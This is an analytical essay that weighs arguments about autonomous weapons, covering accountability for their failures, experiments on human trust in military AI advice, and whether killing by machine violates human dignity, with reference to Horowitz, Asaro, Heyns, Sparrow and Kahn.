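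Horowitz proposes training operators. If they understand how the weapon works and feel personally accountable for using it, armies can "theoretically" avoid the accountability gap. Operators would also need to understand the place where they use it. Filler gives the example of an algorithm, trained in cities, that flags certain behaviour as hostile even though it is ordinary in the countryside. The software works to specification, and the fault lies with whoever relied on its certificate. Such training would narrow the gap by making more failures foreseeable. Some of the gap would remain, because the duty covers only failures that someone could predict, and the hard version of the robot-soldier case involves one that no one could.

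### Holding the commander liable

Horowitz also suggests holding the commander accountable for the robot's war crimes, as armies generally do for crimes by a commander's unit. Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains why the doctrine of command responsibility fits machines badly. The doctrine requires an underlying crime, and a robot can't commit one because it lacks the necessary mental state. Even if the law waived that requirement, the commander might lack the technical knowledge to foresee a specific unlawful act. A commander who did foresee it might be unable to stop it because communications had failed or the robot acted too fast. Punishing the robot afterwards would be meaningless. Prosecutors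 could instead charge the commander directly, but Human Rights Watch thinks this would work only in the rare cases where they could prove that the commander meant to use the weapon to commit a crime.

These are strong objections to relying on the law as it stood in 2015. Human Rights Watch uses them to argue for a ban, but they support that conclusion less well because states can create new offences. A law against recklessly deploying an autonomous weapon would cover the commander who ignored the trial results, without requiring the weapon itself to be guilty of a crime.

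A law holding commanders responsible for an autonomous weapon's wrongful killings could not fairly punish a commander who did everything right. Horowitz concedes that such punishment is arguably unfair, though he adds that the threat of it would give commanders a strong incentive to use the weapon only when they were confident in it. The incentive is real, but it doesn't answer Sparrow, whose premise requires that someone bear responsibility *justly*, and convicting an innocent officer would not meet that condition.

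A better reply is that commanders know any weapon sometimes fails, so one who authorizes its use knowingly takes a risk with other people's lives. If the risk was reasonable, she is not guilty of a crime, but she can still tell the victims' relatives that she authorized the weapon's use and why. Sparrow's wording allows for this, because he asks that someone accept responsibility *or* be capable of being held responsible. If the commander accepted responsibility, that would meet much of his demand for respect, though prosecutors would still have no one to convict.

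The essay's last suggestion is to borrow from vicarious liability, under which one party pays for harm that another causes. For example, an employer pays for an employee's negligent driving even if the employer did nothing wrong. The model suits a government and its weapons quite well, since the government can pay without anyone having to decide which officer was at fault.

American law currently makes it hard for victims to sue. Human Rights Watch explains that the US military is immune from suits over its policy choices, its combat activities and its acts abroad. Contractors that build a weapon to government specifications, without deliberately misleading the military, share much of that protection. Victims would also need money and expert witnesses to show that complex software was defective. Congress could remove these obstacles with a scheme that paid victims on proof of harm alone.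 Human Rights Watch rightly objects that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it condemns nobody. But a family that has lost its income may care a good deal about the money, and at present it would probably get neither compensation nor accountability.

### The Patriot shootdowns

People already die in war without anyone being held accountable. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated system for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe made errors, and the crews worked in an organisation that routinely defaulted to the automated settings. Horowitz notes that nobody was held personally accountable for the malfunction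 in the shootdown he discusses, and asks whether autonomous weapons should have to meet a higher standard.

One objection is that an existing gap in accountability does not excuse a new one. If the dead airmen's families never got a proper answer, that is a reason to improve the rules for Patriots. Sparrow could also accept the Patriot deaths as accidents and still object to an army that let machines choose targets every day, because deaths that no one could be blamed for would then be a normal result of how it fought.

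Still, the case is poor evidence that no one could be blamed. The batteries had crews, and the Army had taught them to trust the automatic settings, a habit it could have changed. Filler seems right that this was an institutional choice. The best answer to Horowitz's question is therefore to hold every weapon to the same standard, one stricter than the Army applied in 2003.

### Feeling responsible

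Legal accountability concerns whom a court or an army can punish. Horowitz also worries about moral offloading, in which people stop feeling responsible for the use of force because a machine made the decision. A person's legal liability may not match how responsible they feel. For example, a general may be fully liable but feel nothing, and a drone pilot may feel guilty for life even though no court would convict them.

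Horowitz thinks remote control has not produced much offloading among operators, and cites research showing that drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress disorder at rates similar to those of pilots in the cockpit. His source is a 2013 *New York Times* report on a study by the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center, a Pentagon body, which compared the medical records of the two groups of Air Force pilots for a dozen conditions, including depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. Drone pilots had more diagnoses, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for age, deployments and other factors. The essay's claim is therefore roughly right for mental health problems in general, but somewhat too specific in naming only post-traumatic stress disorder.

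The study did not examine the causes of the pilots' problems, which might come from long shifts as much as from killing. It also provides limited evidence about autonomous weapons. Filler attributes the strain on drone crews to hours of close, high-definition watching before and after the strike. Someone who launches a missile that finds its own target sees none of that. If watching keeps the killing real to the pilot, autonomy removes what made the drone result reassuring.

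Horowitz expects munitions to change accountability little, since a person still fires them. Training matters more with platforms, since the person who activates one may not understand the mission or the machine. He sees the greatest risk in operational systems, because people might stop feeling responsible for the war's casualties if an algorithm planned the campaign instead of supplying one input to human judgment. Filler calls a milder version of this a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and procedural checks let leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act.

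Some of this would happen without any breach of the law. Armies often leave lawful targets alone, sometimes because they lack the staff to find them all. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives an example in which human analysts find a hundred legitimate targets in a year, while software finds fifty a day. A commander who struck every one might commit no crime, and improving criminal liability would not make that commander ask whether all the strikes were worth the deaths.

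### Three experiments on trusting the machine

Researchers have begun to test the related question of whether people defer too much to military software, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% as knowledge and experience increased, then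 fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to rely on it. Because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, switching was often correct, so these figures measure how often people relied on the advice rather than how often they made mistakes.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point and measured mistakes directly. For comparison they took 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer:

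| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice from the AI | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public followed it. Both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and the cadets were no better than the public in that respect. Rejecting good advice can also kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner in 1988, and the crew overrode it.

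The cadets' advantage may come from their training, but the experiment can't establish that, because they volunteered for bonus points and the two surveys were three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

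*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closer to real targeting. The researchers built a detailed replica of a military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information removed the difference, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

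Together, the results count against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests without checking it, but they don't show what happens when an army's procedures tell soldiers to do so. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the orders, and no test of individual psychology would reveal it.

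The experiments are even weaker evidence about felt responsibility. They recorded choices, and nobody died as a result. An officer may reject the machine's advice to protect a career, or follow it and still feel responsible for the outcome. In all three experiments, a person made each decision after seeing the advice. With an autonomous weapon, the person who might feel responsible makes only the earlier decision to launch.

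### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The Pentagon attaches responsibility to that earlier decision. Directive 3000.09, which Horowitz's office rewrote in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each engagement, which is known as having a human in the loop. Horowitz wrote in 2025 that the directive deliberately omits the phrase "human in the loop". With an AI-guided air-to-air missile, a commander authorises force and a pilot launches, and nobody can override the missile after that. In Horowitz's view, those two decisions supply the required judgment, and the commander remains accountable.

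It is reasonable to exercise human judgment early. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-moment overrides are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm, because time is short and information incomplete. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, since manual correction makes a crash more likely, but remain responsible for the aircraft. But a catapult launch is brief and nearly the same every time. The less a weapon's task resembles one, the less a commander's prior approval covers what the weapon does, and the word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon to decide how much difference is too much.

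The rule still appears to be in force, since the Pentagon does not seem to have published the update that the White House ordered in June 2026. But the directive mainly governs how the department develops and fields weapons. Horowitz told Schneider that separate policy on the use of force, tied to treaty obligations, keeps humans involved on the battlefield. Schneider asked what use any of this would be if a defence secretary ignored the law. Horowitz replied that this would be a problem with the Pentagon and not with AI. That is fair, but it means his account of responsibility works only where someone is willing to enforce it.

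That condition is hardest to meet among senior leaders. Horowitz's larger worry in 2026 was that they would trust AI too much, because the procedures, training and incentives that discipline soldiers don't necessarily apply to the people who command them. No experiment has yet tested a defence secretary on the replica. If the pattern that Horowitz and Kahn found in the public holds for politicians, those most likely to defer to the machine are the ones who have used AI just enough to feel at ease with it.

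## Whether a machine's choice to kill violates human dignity

Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks only lawful targets, hits the wrong person less often than a soldier would, and has a commander who is accountable for whatever it does. The objections about lawfulness and accountability would be much weaker. Critics who make the dignity argument think the weapon would still wrong the people it killed, because no human being decided that they should die.

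### The argument in Asaro and Heyns

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro starts from what the laws of war require of a soldier. He denies that distinction is a rule for sorting people into two groups. A civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in the fighting, and the Red Cross sets three tests for direct participation. The act must threaten enough harm, cause it directly, and aim to help one side against the other. Applying those tests to a man with a phone beside a road means working out what he is doing and why. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because it requires weighing lives against a military objective when neither has a fixed value. Asaro concludes that the law imposes a duty to deliberate, which only a human can carry out.

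Asaro objects even to machines that decide accurately, and he argues this by comparing killing with judging in court. He takes a defendant's right to due process to be the right to question the rules and appeal to human understanding. A program that reached correct verdicts more often than judges would still deny the defendant this right, so "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". Similarly, he argues that an officer may hand the authority to kill only to another responsible human, and must then supervise that person. A machine can't bear responsibility, so in his view it can't receive this authority, and the deaths it causes on its own are arbitrary however accurate it is.

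The comparison with courts is strained because an enemy soldier gets nothing like a hearing. Soldiers may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy without warning and without asking whether he ever wanted to fight. Asaro can plausibly claim less for the victim, namely that a person should first consider whether this killing is justified.

Christof Heyns, a legal scholar who was then investigating unlawful killings for the United Nations, made that smaller claim in a 2013 report. He asks the reader to assume that the weapons comply with the law and save lives overall. If it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, he writes, no level of technical competence can justify using these weapons, even against enemy fighters. He argues that a person has to make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. Machines "lack morality and mortality" and so, in his view, should not have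 power over life and death.

Horowitz quotes a different sentence from Heyns, that such decisions "may require compassion and intuition". In Heyns's report, that sentence is part of a passage on what robots do badly, so it supports an objection about performance that might not apply to better robots. The argument about who makes the decision comes some forty paragraphs later and would apply even to a perfect robot.

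If Asaro and Heyns are right, autonomous weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. Most objectionable weapons are objectionable because of what they tend to do, which an engineer could in principle fix, but nothing can fix a means that is inherently evil. Rape is the clearest example, since no commander could defend it by showing that it would shorten the war.

The argument also differs from the "instinctual revulsion" at killing by machine that a United Nations research institute, quoted in the essay, found in people. Revulsion may be a response to a real wrong or only to something unfamiliar, and it can wear off. Asaro's claim is about what a killer owes the person killed, and whether it is true doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the robots disturbing.

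### Whether the manner of death is the point

Horowitz grants that the argument has moral force but doubts that it identifies a problem unique to machines. People who join an army know they may die, and he asks what difference the "how" makes once they are dead. Being shot in the head by a machine is not clearly worse than being bludgeoned by a person, set on fire or hit by a cruise missile. He suspects that the argument "may romanticize warfare". Impersonal killing on an industrial scale long predates robots. Nearly 60,000 British soldiers were killed or wounded on the first day of the Somme, and American bombers burned much of Tokyo.

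The comparison of deaths doesn't answer the argument, because its defenders don't claim that death by machine hurts more. Two people can die of identical injuries, one in an accident and one by murder, and only the second has been wronged by a decision to kill them. The point about accepting risk also leaves out conscripts and civilians, who were most of the dead in Tokyo.

Past atrocities also do not show that dignity has no place in war. The firebombing of Tokyo could itself be called an affront to dignity, and armies should not add another. Heyns argues that the leaders who made the central decisions in the world wars saw what they had done and founded the United Nations to prevent a repetition. He credits the long absence of a world war partly to this insistence that humans answer for killing. He may give it too much weight, since nuclear weapons also gave governments a strong reason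 for restraint, but he does explain why a human decision might matter even in a slaughter.

Part of Horowitz's reply still holds. An artillery crew shelling a map square does not consider any particular person in it, and few people think artillery is evil in itself. Anyone who makes the dignity argument must either condemn much of ordinary warfare or find a difference between the shell and the robot. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, accepts that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways but finds that they are not unique in this, and advises critics not to rely on dignity alone.

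### The robot as killer and the robot as tool

Sparrow, who made the accountability argument in 2007, looked for that difference in *Robots and respect* (2016). Sparrow borrows Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, whatever one person does to another must be directed at them as a person. On this view, a soldier who asks whether someone is a combatant already shows respect, by allowing that the person might have a right not to be attacked. When a robot launches the attack, nobody relates to the victim in this way.

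Sparrow then finds a serious weakness in his own case, which assumes that the robot does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the officer who sends it does the killing, and the relation holds between the officer and the victims. The officer doesn't know who they will be, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. With a landmine, the victim's identity isn't even settled when the soldier lays it. Sparrow accepts that at least some autonomous weapons will have no agency, and the strong version of the argument fails for those weapons.

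Sparrow falls back on social conventions about what counts as respect. Societies differ on how to treat a corpse respectfully, yet mutilating an enemy's body is a war crime, even though the dead feel nothing. He argues that most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin. As long as they do, an officer who sends one expresses contempt, even if the officer feels none. He thinks this is enough to justify a ban, but admits that it gives the ban a weaker foundation than other critics have claimed.

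This version avoids the problem of artillery, since no comparable convention condemns shells. But it is unclear how much a convention can outweigh. A guest should take off her shoes in a house where that is the custom, but a firefighter should not stop to do it. If the robot would spare civilians whom soldiers would kill, showing contempt for the enemy by using it looks like the lesser wrong. But most people would refuse to mutilate corpses even if it frightened the enemy into retreating, so some conventions of respect are much harder to override than the custom about shoes. Whether the convention against killing by robot is one of them depends on how strongly people feel about it.

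### Dignity as a reason to use the weapons

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (Kahn, 2022) argues that respecting dignity sometimes requires using an autonomous weapon. Kahn imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The officer can send soldiers who will probably attack civilians or a very advanced autonomous weapon that reliably distinguishes civilians from fighters. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if taking the position would also stop the enemy from committing mass abuses against civilians. In a third version, disciplined soldiers are also available, but the weapon is more accurate than they are. Kahn thinks the officer should still use the weapon unless there is some other reason not to.

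Kahn takes the charge of contempt seriously. He compares killing by machine to having a robot exterminate diseased vermin in a derelict building, which nobody minds, and he understands why people object to treating humans that way. But he argues that some indignities are graver than others, and that the graver one takes priority when two conflict. Torture and enslavement are grave because they attack a person's basic ability to direct their own life. He puts failing to protect civilians in the same group because it gets people killed who chose not to fight. He considers an expression of contempt less grave because it does not by itself reduce anyone's ability to live as they choose.

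The ranking is plausible for civilians, but it answers Asaro less fully than it seems to. Kahn counts an attack as respecting basic dignity if it is necessary, distinguishes fighters from civilians, does not target civilians and keeps incidental harm to them to a minimum. A machine can meet that standard by behaving as a responsible soldier would. Asaro objects that behaving like someone who deliberates is not the same as deliberating, and Kahn's standard leaves out that difference by design. Kahn also wrote in July 2022 that there were few if any settings where such weapons could be expected to outperform well-trained, conscientious soldiers. His cases show that the objection isn't absolute, but they don't show that any army then had a weapon that qualified as an exception.

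### Four hard cases

Horowitz tests the argument on cases where good outcomes and human agency conflict. In one, he imagines a version of the radar-hunting Harpy that could tell whether a radar stood on top of a hospital. It would be better at distinguishing military from civilian targets, but a machine would now be making a choice that belongs to the person who launches it.

If the new software can only call off attacks, the clever Harpy hits only radars that the simple Harpy would also have hit, so nobody dies who would otherwise have lived. The extra choice therefore seems to wrong no one. Asaro's principle doesn't favor either version, because it requires a considered human decision in each use of force, and neither version has one for each radar. The more realistic danger is that crews will stop checking the area for hospitals because they expect the weapon to do it.

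An electric fence kills people without anyone deciding that those particular people should die. Horowitz considers such a fence acceptable if it is clearly labelled and stands where almost any intrusion is hostile. He cautiously extends the point to the SGR-1, a South Korean gun with some automatic targeting that faces the demilitarised zone with North Korea, because almost anyone it could aim at would be a lawful target.

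The fence around a substation is a good counterexample to the claim that every death needs its own human decision, because people chose where to put it and a person who reads the sign can stay away. The gun on the Korean border is a weaker counterexample, because North Korean soldiers have crossed the zone to defect. A guard can see raised hands and wait, but a gun that fired on movement alone would kill defectors, the people its owners would most want to let through. Automatic killing is tolerable in these cases mostly because humans have made sure that almost no innocent person can be in the way, which is harder to do on a border than around a substation.

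Horowitz also imagines software that designs a battle plan for human soldiers to carry out. The soldiers choose their own targets, so every victim has a human killer. He wonders whether this is less troubling than a drone hunting insurgents, and admits that the question sounds odd. One real advantage over the drone is that a soldier on the spot can accept a surrender. But if the plan sends the army through a town instead of around it, that choice may decide the fate of more people than any soldier's decision to fire, and no human weighed it. Asaro would not be satisfied either, since he requires the human who decides to have enough time and information, and says that a person hurried into approving targets on a screen may be "no better than an automaton". Someone who cares about human judgment in killing should therefore worry at least as much about who makes the plan as about who fires.

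In the last case, the attack is more precise because no human takes part in targeting or firing. Horowitz thinks it would almost certainly satisfy the basic rules on conduct in war, but that one might still consider the lack of human involvement an ethical defect. He leaves open whether it is one.

Suppose that a pilot's attack on a gun battery would kill ten villagers and an autonomous one would kill four. Asaro proposes giving the pilot the software as an adviser, which keeps both the precision and the human decision. That is the right answer whenever it is possible. But when jamming has cut the link, or the attack is too fast for a person to follow, the officer has to choose between the two attacks. Under a strict dignity argument, the officer must send the pilot, and six more villagers die so that the enemy gunners are killed by a person. Few of the villagers would think this respected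 their dignity. Heyns adds that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law demands, while machines built to meet the legal minimum never will. This is a real loss, but it is a loss in outcomes, so it can be weighed against the six lives.

These cases support a weaker principle than Asaro's. An army needs a good reason to kill without a human decision, but saving civilians can be a good enough reason.

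Horowitz's answer again depends on which of his three types of weapon is involved. He expects munitions to raise few new questions of dignity, since a person still fires them and has the same relationship as before to whoever they hit. He thinks platforms need more thought, though he is less troubled by one that attacks ships and aircraft on a clear battlefield, or defends a fixed position, than by one in a city. Operational systems pose the largest challenge in his view. This order seems right, but the fence and the battle plan suggest that how much the human who decided knew about the people who would die is more basic than the type of weapon.

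### How fixed the revulsion is

Sparrow's version of the argument depends on what people think. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 39% of Americans strongly opposed weapons that choose targets and fire without a human in the loop, and another 16% somewhat opposed them. In a 2016 Duck of Minerva blog post about the survey, *How not to measure the public conscience*, Carpenter writes that a majority of military personnel were also opposed and that people who were unsure leaned toward caution. In a survey that Human Rights Watch published in 2021, 61% were opposed. Of those, 66% gave as a reason that machines should not be allowed to kill, or about 41% of everyone asked. The other opponents may have had doubts about reliability or other worries unrelated to dignity.

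Horowitz suspected that such surveys left out the circumstances in which the weapons might be developed or used. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he ran two experiments in which he asked Americans a version of Carpenter's question and varied the circumstances. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. People were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops.

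Carpenter disputed Horowitz's conclusions. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), where he still called her survey "path-breaking". Both sets of results can be true, since many people dislike the weapons but would accept them under threat. This is a problem for Sparrow, because a taboo that people drop when their own side is in danger is weaker than the taboo on mutilating corpses. But people also excuse torture when an interviewer describes a ticking bomb, and this doesn't show that torture is acceptable. The experiments measure what people will tolerate, so they don't affect the arguments of Asaro and Heyns, which never depended on public opinion.

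Horowitz has become more dismissive. In 2016 he called the case of precision without a human "tricky" and worth further thought. By 2026, as his remark about the tired 18-year-old showed, he saw little in the ethical arguments as long as a human stayed responsible. He told Schneider that people tend to conflate the moral objection with "pretty legitimate concerns" about whether the weapons would work. That is often true, and the essay's own use of Heyns is an example. Keeping a human responsible also meets part of Heyns's demand, because a responsible commander can carry the moral burden of the deaths. It doesn't answer Asaro, who wants a human to decide on each attack as well as be accountable for it. Horowitz made the remark in conversation, in reply to a comparison with self-driving cars, and did not discuss the dignity argument there.

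### What the argument would justify in law

Asaro wants a treaty that would prohibit a way of deciding to kill rather than a particular device. Its central principle would be that nobody may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision in each use of force. He would let negotiators debate exemptions for borderline cases such as missile defences, which fits the dignity argument because those systems target missiles rather than people.

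The UN human rights chief has called for a narrower rule, a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. It would ban a drone that hunts insurgents but allow the Phalanx gun to shoot at missiles. The rule is sensible as a safety measure, because it is much harder for a machine to tell a fighter from a farmer than a tank from a tractor. It fits the dignity argument less well, because a missile that selects a landing craft by itself has targeted an object, but the thirty soldiers aboard still die by a machine's choice, as they would if it had selected each of them.

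Governments have not agreed on either rule. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 reportedly ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Without a treaty, Asaro has to rely on his claim that the existing laws of war already require human judgment in every decision to kill. The Pentagon reads those laws differently, and its directive accepts judgment exercised before launch.
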